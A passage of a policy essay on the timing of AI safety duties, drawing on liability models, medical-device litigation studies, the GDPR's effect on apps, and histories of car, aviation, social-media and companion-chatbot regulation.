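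In their model, the first users add the most information. Suppose a trial with 100,000 people is certain to produce useful information, and the chance of producing it rises with the square root of the number of people. A trial with 10,000 people then has a 32 percent chance, and one with 25,000 has a 50 percent chance. A small trial can catch a harm that affects one user in a hundred, but it would probably miss the hypothetical chatbot's harm, which affects one user in 100,000 per year.

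*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines learning through time with learning through use and recommends capping how fast a company may scale up. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. This policy gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator does not know how the company learns, and it does not require the regulator to decide in advance whether Acemoglu or Gans is right.

Companies that buy AI face a smaller version of the same problem. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) finds that rapid progress makes AI more valuable to a business but doesn't necessarily make it wise to commit to today's version. A hospital might try a diagnostic program on one ward and sign a long contract only when it knows more. The trial is useful if what the staff learn also applies to the next program.

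### When liability does better than a ban

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) presents a later model in which two competing technologies may each be harmful, researchers can improve either, and only use reveals the harm. Gans compares four kinds of regulation: a ban on research, a ban on adoption, a tax on adopting a technology once people know it is harmful, and liability for harm that occurs. Liability does at least as well as the tax, the tax does at least as well as the ban on adoption, and the ban on research comes last.

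Suppose technology A does 1.5 units of harm and is worth 1 unit to its users, so society should not use it. If researchers improve it until it is worth 2, it brings a net gain of 0.5. A ban on adoption would remove the reason to improve it, but a ban on research would be even worse, because it would stop the improvement while people kept using the harmful version.

Technology B is worth 1 unit and has a 40 percent chance of doing the same harm, so its expected value to society is 0.4, slightly less than that of the improved A. But if only A is taxed, a company that finds the two equally suitable will choose B, because A is worth 0.5 after tax and B appears to be worth 1. Under full liability, the company expects to pay 0.6 for B's possible harm, so it values B at 0.4 and chooses A.

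The advantage shrinks if the people responsible cannot pay in full. If they can lose only the 1 unit that B earned, the expected payment falls to 0.4 and B looks better than A again. Gans lets sectors differ in how well each technology suits them. With these figures, the best outcome is for 56 percent of sectors to use A. Under limited liability, 45 percent do, and under the tax, only 33 percent.

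The ranking also depends on the size of the harm. If A did 3 units of harm, even the improved version would do more harm than good, and Gans accepts that this strengthens the case for a ban. A nudification app is a plausible example, because making it more capable would not make it worth having. Gans also assumes that both the technology's maker and its user are liable and that courts can establish the harm, which he calls relatively optimistic.

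Liability also has little effect on a developer that underestimates its own risks. Taxes have a similar problem. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, taxes based on expected or actual harm do not lead developers to do the right amount of testing if the regulator cannot observe what they believe. A required trial works even if the developer does not share the regulator's fears.

Gans's result is therefore a strong argument against banning a moderately harmful technology whose makers can pay damages. It applies much less to the advance duties in the AI Act or the Center for Humane Technology's framework. Most of those duties require testing, records or disclosure, which Gans did not compare with liability.

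### What follows for the timing of duties

Both of the original models concern how fast people should adopt a technology, but postponing a safety obligation does not postpone the product. Employers can buy hiring software throughout the EU's extra sixteen months. Acemoglu and Lensman would delay adoption in high-damage sectors while society learned more, and they cite the proposed AI Act, with its stricter rules for high-risk uses, as an example of this approach. Their argument for waiting does not support the EU's decision to postpone the duties while letting high-risk uses spread.

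Gans's argument justifies immediate release only if somebody is watching for harm. In his model, full adoption always reveals a real harm. In practice, a rejected applicant may never learn that a program made a mistake, and a doctor treating depression may never ask whether the patient uses a chatbot. In the reversible example, with a 35 percent chance of harm, immediate release produces a gain of 0.185 if use always reveals a real harm, but a loss of about 0.29 if use reveals it only half the time. Immediate release is worthwhile only if use reveals the harm at least 80 percent of the time.

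Duties to keep records and report incidents should therefore start with the first sale, and people who favour rapid deployment have the most reason to want them. If these duties start three years later, society takes the risk of the early releases but loses much of the information they could have provided about harm.

A similar argument supports requiring developers to be able to withdraw a product. At a 35 percent chance of harm, making adoption reversible changes the right choice from no adoption to full adoption. For a hosted chatbot, the requirement might mean keeping an older version ready and telling business customers how to switch to it.

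The timing of compulsory tests should depend more on the product. A duty to test a powerful model's hacking ability before its weights become public is reasonable now, because testers can measure that ability and nobody can recall the weights. A long compulsory study of how a chatbot changes friendships would be harder to justify before release, because a small group might not reveal the effect and the company can change the chatbot later. Releasing the chatbot in stages and monitoring its effects would probably teach more.

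Gans's model does not show that legislators can safely wait for evidence before writing any rules, because its planner stops using a harmful technology as soon as the first period ends. A parliament may need years to pass a law, and adoption is in effect irreversible during those years if companies won't withdraw the product themselves. The figures also leave out what a duty costs companies and the products they might abandon because of it. A test may be worth losing one period of benefits, but far more is lost if it stops a useful product from ever appearing.

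## What safety obligations have done to innovation

Researchers can measure whether an obligation has kept useful products from appearing if they can find similar products that it did not affect. Much of the best evidence comes from medical devices, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps records of applications to sell new ones and injured patients often sue. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo did three of the main studies. The results differ depending on who has to pay for harm and whether buyers know about the risk.

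### Liability for suppliers

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. The joints began to break up inside patients, and many lawsuits drove Vitek into bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic used in the implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from it in total. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but defending itself took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

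DuPont stopped selling materials for all permanent implants, including pacemakers and heart valves. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992, after patients sued silicone suppliers over breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation*, measured how losing DuPont as a supplier affected new implants. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in patents for implants with the change in patents for other medical devices, whose makers could still buy from DuPont. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those implants might themselves have discouraged work on them.

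In Galasso and Luo's 2019 draft, implant categories averaged about 36 percent fewer patents a year from 1990 on than they would have if their earlier gap with other categories had stayed the same. The draft covers 46,645 patents with application dates from 1985 to 1995, in about 2,700 narrow technical categories. Before 1990, implant categories averaged 0.52 fewer patents a year than other categories. From 1990 on, the other categories averaged 2.06, so the same gap would have put implant categories at 1.54. They averaged about 0.98.

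This calculation assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the lawsuits. Nobody can observe that directly, but the gap hardly changed in the five years before 1990 and then kept widening until 1995. Some companies may have moved their research from implants to other devices, which would exaggerate the difference. Galasso and Luo estimate that such shifts account for at most 17 percent of the effect.

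Implant patenting might have fallen because patients lost confidence in implants generally, or because implant makers feared lawsuits against themselves. Galasso and Luo compared American implant makers with foreign ones, which faced the same liability law when they sold in the United States but could more easily buy materials elsewhere. The American companies' implant patenting fell significantly more. The number of implant operations did not fall significantly compared with other procedures. The shortage of materials is therefore the most likely main cause.

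The decline affected companies of every size, but was smaller for the six largest. Patents that later inventors cited most often, a rough sign of value, also declined, so the industry lost good ideas as well as marginal ones. Galasso and Luo put the loss at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they call the figure illustrative. It does not fully account for the injuries that patients avoided because some bad implants never reached the market.

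The suppliers' own polymer patenting did not fall, even at DuPont. Galasso and Luo explain this with a simple model. Suppose that each implant maker would pay somewhere between 0 and 1 for a unit of material, after covering its own development costs, and that makers are spread evenly over this range. The material costs nothing to produce, but each unit sold brings the supplier an expected liability cost of l. The supplier earns most by charging

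p = (1 + l)/2

and a share 1 − p of the makers buy the material and develop implants.

| Expected liability per unit (l) | Price (p) | Share of implant makers that buy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 1 or more | No sale | None |

Once the expected liability reaches 1, no implant maker will pay enough to make a sale worthwhile, so the supplier leaves the implant market but keeps selling to its other customers. Polymer sales for implants were worth about 0.005 percent as much as sales to other industries, so DuPont gave up almost no revenue. The implant makers lost a material they often could not replace.

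Contracts might have prevented some of this. Many suppliers that stayed required implant makers to promise to cover the suppliers' legal costs, and asked for proof that the makers had enough insurance and assets to do so. But such a promise from a small company is worth little after the company goes bankrupt, as Vitek did.

Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. The Act exempts a supplier from liability if it took no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and its material was not itself dangerous or defective. It also lets the supplier ask a court to dismiss the case early. Early dismissal matters because existing law already gave suppliers some protection, but DuPont had to spend ten years proving that it applied.

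Four or five years after the Act, American implant patenting had returned to its old level relative to other devices. The evidence on what caused the recovery is weaker than the evidence on what caused the fall, because implant makers had also found new suppliers and offered better contracts. Patenting never rose above its old relative level to make up for the lost years, so the missing inventions were probably lost rather than delayed.

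### Liability for makers

Michael Porter argued that strict environmental rules can help companies, but in 1990 he called American product liability "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". Galasso and Luo (2026) tested this claim in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, using lawsuits against device makers.

Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen were defendants in mass litigation involving 215,483 individual cases, according to their 2024 summary of the research. During litigation, a defendant was about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new device in the category at issue. In their 2024 draft, the chance of at least one application in a given year was 37 percent without litigation, so it fell to about 22 percent during litigation. The litigation typically lasted seven years.

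Other companies selling the same type of device also introduced fewer new products, but their decline was about half as large. The defendants did not introduce fewer products in other categories, even closely related ones, and their patenting did not fall. New product introductions returned to their earlier rate around the second year after the litigation ended.

The companies apparently kept inventing but waited to sell their new devices. If a company redesigns a hip implant during a lawsuit, the patients' lawyers may use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective, though states differ on whether courts will admit such evidence. The slowdown began soon after the litigation did and ended only when the litigation ended, whether that took three years or ten. This timing fits the legal explanation better than the idea that companies needed time to develop safer devices.

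Devices introduced during and after the litigation seem to have been safer than earlier ones. They had fewer reports of deaths and injuries, and deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of all reported problems. Companies also filed more safety-related patents while the litigation lasted. However, Galasso and Luo had no data on how often hospitals used each device. A device may have few reports because few patients received it, or because doctors avoided using it on the sickest patients.

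A further problem is that patients do not sue companies at random. Bad publicity, for example, might lead to lawsuits and also discourage new products. Galasso and Luo dealt with this by using two features of American regulation that made lawsuits more or less likely:

- From 1999 to 2019 the FDA kept 5.8 million reports of device problems in a database that the public could not see. Public reports made litigation more likely, but hidden ones did not.
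- After the Supreme Court's *Riegel* decision in 2008 shielded fully reviewed devices from most claims, litigation over them fell compared with other high-risk devices.

When Galasso and Luo used only the differences in litigation that came from these two sources, new products fell by even more than 40 percent. But when they controlled for trends within very narrow areas of technology, their original estimate halved. The evidence that litigation slows new products is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

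The threat of a lawsuit may affect a company differently from an actual lawsuit. Galasso and Luo's *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, published by Brookings, describes two earlier studies of how that threat affects innovation. Viscusi and Moore found that large American manufacturers with higher liability insurance costs did more research and development, unless those costs were exceptionally high. Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell in states that limited doctors' liability for malpractice. Doctors who expect fewer lawsuits have less reason to buy equipment that helps them avoid mistakes.

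Viscusi and Moore's result is a correlation, and companies that do a lot of research may also make riskier products. Still, both studies give some support to Weil's view that people overstate how much liability deters innovation. The implant case is different because DuPont's possible losses were thousands of times greater than its revenue from the product.

### When buyers learn about a risk

In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain CT scans, which combine many X-rays into a detailed image. The hospital had set up the scanner incorrectly, and the FDA later concluded that the manufacturers had not broken its rules. The New York Times published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over the next two years, and surveys suggest that patients and doctors became much more aware of the danger.

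Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, examined how manufacturers responded to this change in what buyers knew. They compared patents for radiation safety with other patents for X-ray and CT equipment. From 2010 to 2015 the safety categories averaged about 3.4 patents a year, about 110 percent more than the 1.6 expected from the earlier gap between the two groups. Companies may have moved engineers from image quality to safety, which would exaggerate the increase by reducing the other patents. Measured against patents for other kinds of medical equipment, the increase was between 36 and 87 percent.

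Applications to sell new radiation-based diagnostic devices rose by about 30 percent compared with other devices. This estimate is less certain, but the increase came mainly from products whose applications mentioned the radiation dose.

Some of the improvements were simple, such as a warning when the dose was too high. Manufacturers also revived iterative reconstruction, a method from the 1970s that starts with a guess at the image and improves it step by step. It can reduce the dose by up to 90 percent. They had shelved it because it took about 45 minutes to produce one slice of an image, while the standard method took 30 seconds. Even with modern computers it was slower, and radiologists had to get used to the different look of the images. Buyers had wanted speed and sharp images, but after the accidents more of them were willing to accept these drawbacks for a lower dose.

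The scanner study is about publicity, not a legal duty to disclose. An AI Data Sheet like the one the Center for Humane Technology proposes would attract much less attention than a national scandal. In addition, the scanner buyers were hospitals, which could compare machines and had reasons to worry about patients and their own liability. Disclosure might have a similar effect on AI that hospitals buy, but probably a weaker one on consumer chatbots.

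### Approval before sale

Safety duties that a company must meet before selling a product can delay it even if nobody ever sues. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to bring a new type of medical device to the FDA waited 7.2 months (34 percent) longer for approval than the companies that followed it, which implies waits of roughly 28 and 21 months. Stern roughly estimates that a delay that long costs a company at least 7 percent of its total spending to develop a high-risk device and bring it to market.

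Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, which suggests that pioneers wait longer for reasons other than the difficulty of assessing a new invention. A company that does not know what evidence a regulator wants may have to find out through a slow exchange of questions and documents, and later applicants can copy the result. The first developers of high-risk AI could be in a similar position because the EU lacks technical standards for it.

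*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some established types of device but not for others. The affected types gained more and better new technologies, especially from smaller companies and companies with less experience of regulation. More companies entered the market, and the prices of procedures using the devices fell. A Cato Institute summary of the research adds that deregulation can make products safer.

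That last result is surprising. It is possibly because a device that no longer goes through the strictest review also loses its protection from lawsuits under *Riegel*, which gives its maker more reason to be careful. Rogers's findings are good evidence for removing approval requirements from products that people already understand, but much weaker evidence for dropping tests for a new kind of AI agent, because the FDA relaxed its rules only for established types of device.

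Stricter requirements can also help a new product by making buyers trust it. Galasso and Luo cite research by Grennan and Town, which found that higher quality requirements for coronary stents, small tubes that keep arteries open, encouraged adoption by reducing doubts about quality. A hospital that does not trust an AI diagnostic program might likewise buy it sooner if the program had passed a demanding test. The value of a test therefore depends on how long it takes and on what buyers could have found out without it.

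### What happened to apps under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It is mainly a privacy law, but it requires software developers to take precautions in advance, such as protecting users' data by design and getting consent for some uses of it. Many of these developers are small, so their experience may be more relevant to AI start-ups than that of heart-valve makers.

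*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47 percent. The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3 percent of use. The fall in new apps may have mattered more, because the number that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run consumers would lose about a third of the value they get from apps, not counting the benefits of better privacy.

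Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that their study has no unaffected group for comparison. The GDPR applies to any app that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever its developer is. In the year after the law took effect, 42 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 38 to 50 percent of apps from developers in six countries outside the EU. The law may have affected developers everywhere, or something else may have been removing apps worldwide.

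Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google's removal of outdated apps, rather than the GDPR, largely explains why its store lost about a third of its apps in 2018. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and it began removing outdated ones in 2018. The store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day well before the GDPR took effect. Apple had been removing old apps all along, and its store had no comparable loss in 2018.

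Janßen and colleagues have some evidence for their view. Apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to disappear in the quarter after the law took effect as apps that did not. But Google was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, so the difference may not be due to the law. The researchers' survey of 650 German developers gives more direct evidence. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

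The number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which is hard to attribute to Google's clean-up. The GDPR probably reduced the number of new apps, but Janßen and colleagues' estimate that it removed a third of existing ones is much less convincing. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of either change the law caused.

Researchers will have the same difficulty measuring the effects of the AI Act, because it also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. They could compare hiring software, which must meet the high-risk duties from December 2027, with business software that those duties don't cover. The comparison would have to begin well before that date. New apps were already becoming rarer before the GDPR took effect, and AI companies may also change their plans in advance, or change them again when the EU postpones a deadline.

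The cost figures in the AI debate, which are the Commission's estimate of the savings from its package and the American estimate of the overhead from safety rules, are forecasts of what companies will spend. They do not measure how many products companies will delay or abandon, so they cannot be used to judge the effect of safety obligations on innovation.

### How far AI resembles medical devices

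Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where what happened with implants could happen again. Many start-ups build their products on a base model, a general-purpose model that another company supplies. Like DuPont, the supplier sells the same product to many industries, knows little about most of its customers' products and has far more money than most of its customers.

Suppose a start-up uses a base model in a program that advises patients about their medicines. The program recommends dangerous doses, patients sue, and the start-up goes bankrupt. The patients then sue the model's supplier. If the supplier cannot tell careful start-ups from careless ones, the cheapest way to protect itself may be to forbid all medical uses, which would deny the model to careful start-ups too.

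A supplier of AI models has more to lose by withdrawing than DuPont did, because health care could be one of its largest markets. It would probably raise its prices or demand insurance before it withdrew. The risk of withdrawal is greater with open-weight models, whose developers may earn nothing when a start-up downloads a copy. Even a small expected liability could persuade them to stop publishing.

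DuPont's polymer also contributed to the harm differently from an AI model. Vitek chose the material and designed the joint, and DuPont won every trial. In the medicines program, the model itself may produce the dangerous advice. If the model runs on the supplier's own servers, the supplier can also test it on medical questions, watch for misuse and correct it for every customer at once, whereas DuPont could not change a polymer already in someone's jaw.

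The 1998 Act therefore supports a narrow exemption more than it supports general immunity. It protects suppliers that take no part in the design and whose material is not defective. A similar rule for AI might protect a model's supplier when a start-up removes the model's safeguards or ignores a clear warning against medical use. Courts would still have to decide when a model is defective, which is harder than deciding whether a plastic meets its specification.

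In their Brookings article, Galasso and Luo describe a theory by Hay and Spier, who argue that suppliers should pay the damages a bankrupt maker cannot, provided that they can tell safe customers from dangerous ones and so charge the dangerous ones more. If suppliers cannot tell them apart, it may be better to hold only the maker liable. By this reasoning, the case for liability is stronger for a company that can monitor how customers use its model than for one that publishes the weights and never learns who downloaded them.

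A pause like the seven-year one in new devices would also have different effects in AI. A company can keep selling an old hip implant while a case goes through the courts, but a chatbot company that stopped updating its product would soon lose customers and leave a known flaw in place. Legislators could reduce the temptation to wait by barring claimants from using a later safety fix as proof that the earlier version was defective, although this would take useful evidence away from people who already struggle to prove their cases.

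Device makers faced more litigation when reports of problems were public than when the FDA kept them in its hidden database, and lawyers used the public reports to find cases. If an AI company reports incidents only to a regulator, the regulator can act on them, but someone who became ill after months of conversations with a chatbot may never learn that others had the same experience. Product liability would then give the company less reason to be careful than one would expect from the law.

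The evidence on makers comes from large companies. Unlike a start-up with a single AI product, the 45 companies in the litigation study could move money and engineers to other products while a case continued. That may be why the damage stayed within one product category.

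## Whether obligations can be added after a technology has spread

A legislature that delays a safety obligation, whether to protect innovation or to gather evidence, assumes it can still act later. Some advocates of early rules think it can't. Khandhadai (2025), in *Why regulation is essential to tame tech's rush for AI*, calls reactive regulation of such a fast-moving sector "futile" and wants AI companies to owe a duty of care before their products reach the market. But governments have brought some older technologies under control decades late, and some early rules were mistakes.

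### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. A government could easily have changed the design of cars in 1908, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the effects of leaded petrol. By the time people understood both, so much else depended on the car that it was difficult to change.

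Collingridge advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, since he did not think better forecasting would solve this problem. A mistake in such a decision shows up quickly, does little damage in the meantime and costs little to undo. In practice, this means keeping several alternatives going, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and avoiding options with high fixed costs. He also thought competition could make correction harder, because rivals concentrate on improving the same design and stop exploring others.

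Croy objects that keeping a technology correctable costs money, and that nobody knows early on how much is worth spending. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have budgeted for monitoring it. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial. But Croy thinks people are rarely that ignorant. In 1990, for example, people could predict the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could have predicted those of petrol cars. Similarly, the developers of AI companions had already seen what social media companies did to hold teenagers' attention.

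In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson compares the dilemma with several decades of experience and finds it real but less of an obstacle than it sounds. Regulators often catch up when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, as when a new type of engine emits chemicals they already know how to limit. They have more trouble when the harm depends on how people behave, as with social media and adolescents, or when a single name covers many different things, as "artificial intelligence" does. Parson adds that catching up counts as success only if the early damage is not sudden or irreversible.

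### American car safety after 1966

In 1966 about 51,000 people died on American roads. That September, President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new vehicles. The first standards took effect in January 1968, more than half a century after cars began to spread.

Deaths per 100 million miles fell from 5.50 in 1966 to 1.10 in 2011, an average decline of about 3.5 percent a year. They had fallen almost as fast in the 45 years before the Act, by about 3.2 percent a year from 24.09 in 1921. That comparison suggests the Act made little difference, but the earlier progress had stopped by the 1960s, and the rate rose between 1961 and 1966. The trend alone cannot show what would have happened without the Act.

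Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a study from the US road safety agency, estimates how many more people would have died without safety equipment in their vehicles. The estimate uses the agency's comparisons of deaths in cars built just before and just after a model gained each safety feature. In 1,000 frontal collisions with another vehicle that would each have killed an unbelted driver in a 1960 car, steering columns that absorb energy would save 121 of the drivers, seat belts another 369 and air bags another 129, leaving 381 deaths.

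| Year | Deaths per 100 million miles | Share of potential deaths of vehicle occupants prevented by safety equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 4.92 | 0.4% |
| 1966 | 5.50 | 0.9% |
| 1980 | 3.35 | 11% |
| 1988 | 2.32 | 25% |
| 2012 | 1.14 | 56% |

Kahane estimates that the equipment saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. If the estimate for 2012 is right, the death rate that year would have been about 2.07 per 100 million miles without the equipment, about 63 percent lower than in 1966, for reasons such as safer roads and better medical care. With the equipment, the rate fell by 79 percent.

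The Act itself caused only part of that difference. Kahane's total includes equipment that carmakers installed voluntarily or before a standard required it. Seat belts accounted for more than half of the lives saved in 2012, and the largest gains came when states began requiring people to wear them in the mid-1980s. Lives saved per year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988.

Drivers may also have responded to safer cars by taking more risks, and *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) found evidence of this. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman said the 1966 rules seemed to cause more accidents but make them less harmful, so the number of drivers killed did not change. Peltzman now calls the study "a primitive piece of work" but still defends the idea that people offset some of the benefit of safety rules.

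Other researchers soon disputed the result. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) noted that several studies had found that belts and the required designs substantially reduced deaths among vehicle occupants. In *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, Graham and Garber (1984) showed that reasonable changes to Peltzman's statistical model greatly altered its results. They also found that the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives in the 1970s. Kahane's yearly figures for that decade add up to about 29,000, which is consistent with that finding.

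The uncertainty is still large. Robertson later estimated that all road safety measures together, including drunk-driving enforcement, had prevented 5.8 million deaths between 1968 and 2015. That is almost ten times an earlier government figure, according to FairWarning's *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths*. His estimate assumes that deaths would otherwise have reached hundreds of thousands a year. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that most studies based on crash records can't establish cause, because the records leave out everyone who avoided a crash and because people who wear belts may drive differently from those who don't. This criticism also applies to the evidence behind Kahane's estimates.

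Even so, the 1966 Act suggests that late rules can work, though slowly. It probably saved many lives, but the standards applied to new cars, and because of the cost, replacing the old ones took years. Drivers' habits also slowed progress. The government required many 1974 models to have a device that prevented the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement that same year. Lobbying delayed air bags even longer. In 1969, regulators first proposed automatic protection for people who didn't wear belts, but carmakers resisted for years, and air bags became compulsory in all new cars only with the 1998 models.

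Many people died because of the delay. Kahane's percentages imply that the safety equipment and belt habits of 1988 would have saved almost 10,000 vehicle occupants in 1966. The number actually saved that year was 334. Progress has stalled since about 2010. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives an estimated fatality rate of 1.10 for 2025, the same as in 2011.

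### Social media and an early immunity

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act became law in 1996, eight years before Facebook existed. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. In 1995, a New York court had ruled that a service could be liable for a user's post, partly because it moderated its message boards. Congress wanted to let services remove harmful material without taking on that risk. Courts interpreted the protection broadly, so the companies that later built social media had much less reason to worry about lawsuits than carmakers did.

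In *The Dual Imperative*, Carvão (2024) warns against repeating this with AI, but doubts that legislators could have foreseen all the harm. Carvão also notes that similar problems appeared around the world, including where American law did not apply. Section 230 therefore can't be the only cause. In every country, advertising revenue gave companies a reason to keep users online.

Plaintiffs eventually got around the immunity by suing over the design of the services. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a feature that displayed how fast a user was travelling, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the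 state's consumer protection law. These verdicts came thirty years after Section 230 became law, and higher courts may still change them.

Legislatures have also started to act. Platforms in the United States have had to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request since May 2026. Australia has required large platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts since December 2025. According to the Australian regulator, the platforms closed or restricted some 4.7 million accounts within about a month. This suggests that the technical cost of changing the services was never the main obstacle. However, account closures are easier to measure than improvements in health, and some children get around the ban.

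In the United States the main obstacle was the legal immunity in Section 230. Congress could have narrowed the immunity at any time, and did so in 2018 for sex trafficking, but companies that relied on it lobbied to keep it. User habits also made change harder. A teenager whose friends are all on one platform loses a lot by leaving, and a politician who restricts the platform may annoy millions of voters.

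### Aviation rules that the industry wanted

American airlines carried fewer than 6,000 passengers in 1926, when Congress passed the Air Commerce Act. The Act required pilots to have licences and aircraft to have certificates of airworthiness. Manufacturers and airlines had lobbied for it because frequent crashes frightened passengers, investors and insurers. An accident at one company hurt sales at all the others, and a careful company could not easily show that it was safer than a reckless one.

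Passenger numbers reached about 173,000 by 1929, so the rules didn't prevent the industry from growing. They may have helped by making people trust aircraft more, but airmail contracts and excitement over Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic helped too. Flying did not become safe right away. In 1928 and 1929 American airlines had roughly one fatal accident for every million miles flown, whereas in most recent years they have flown billions of miles without one.

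The Act was easy to correct because it left the technical details to the Commerce Department, which could revise its regulations without returning to Congress. The department also had to investigate accidents and publish their causes, so every airline could learn from a crash. After several serious crashes in the 1930s, Congress reorganised the whole system in 1938.

Parson considers civil aviation a success even though its risks are hard to calculate. Aircraft are highly standardised, organisations with technical expertise operate them, and almost everyone agrees that strict safety measures are necessary. AI companies have less reason to agree. A plane crash is public and frightens people away from flying, but someone harmed by a chatbot may never tell anyone, and other users may keep using it.

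### The Locomotive Acts

Britain regulated self-propelled road vehicles long before the modern car existed. The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited them to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. Each needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament was worried about heavy steam engines, which damaged roads and frightened horses. But the Act covered any vehicle not powered by animals, so it also applied to the light petrol cars that appeared in the 1880s.

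Parliament dropped the red flag requirement in 1878 but still required someone to walk in front of the vehicle. It did not free light vehicles from the old rules until 1896, when it also raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour, which regulators reduced to 12. By then French and German companies had a clear lead in making cars.

Some historians doubt that the Acts did much harm. Steam carriages struggled against high road tolls and competition from railways in the 1830s, before the first Locomotive Act. Karl Benz patented his petrol car in Germany in 1886, so the Acts held back modern motoring for about ten years, not thirty. By 1913 Britain was making around 34,000 motor vehicles a year, more than Germany. France made about 45,000 and the United States about 485,000, a difference that has more to do with mass production and the size of the American market than with the Acts.

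The law was the main obstacle to change, because it took an Act of Parliament to exempt even a harmless light car. Railway companies and people who made their living from horses had reasons to favour the restrictions, and Britain had hardly any motorists to oppose them. Once an organised motoring lobby appeared in the mid-1890s, Parliament changed the law quickly. The Acts therefore illustrate a danger of early rules that Collingridge's dilemma can obscure. A rule that keeps a product off the market also prevents it from gaining users who would ask for the rule to change.

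### AI companions

Companion chatbots spread before legislators had written duties for them. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, opened to the public in 2022. By 2025, 72 percent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, according to a survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes the same pattern across generative AI, where many risks became apparent only after companies had deployed the systems to large numbers of people.

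In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued that October, and in May 2025 a federal judge allowed her product liability claims to proceed. In October 2025 the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, and the change took effect in November. Character.AI settled the lawsuit and several others in January 2026. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of another teenager sued it. In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters.

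California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect that same month. The governor had signed it about two weeks before Character.AI's announcement, and senators were proposing to ban AI companions for minors. We therefore cannot tell how much of the company's decision was due to the lawsuits, the new law, the threat of a stricter one or bad publicity. It is also unclear whether the change has made teenagers safer, because some will lie about their age or switch to an app with weaker safeguards.

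Still, a major developer changed its product for minors about three years after launch, far sooner than carmakers or social media companies changed theirs. The change was technically easy because the chatbot ran on the company's own servers. The commercial cost was limited, since the company said minors made up less than a tenth of its users. Section 230 was also a weaker defence than it had been for social media, because it protects a service from liability for what other people write, but a chatbot composes its own replies.

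Changing the product for adults can be much harder. In February 2023 Replika, another companion app, removed erotic role play soon after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop using Italians' personal data, partly because of the risk to children. Many users regarded the chatbot as a partner and were distraught by the change. Removing the feature was technically easy, but users were so used to it that within weeks the company restored it for people who had joined before the change.

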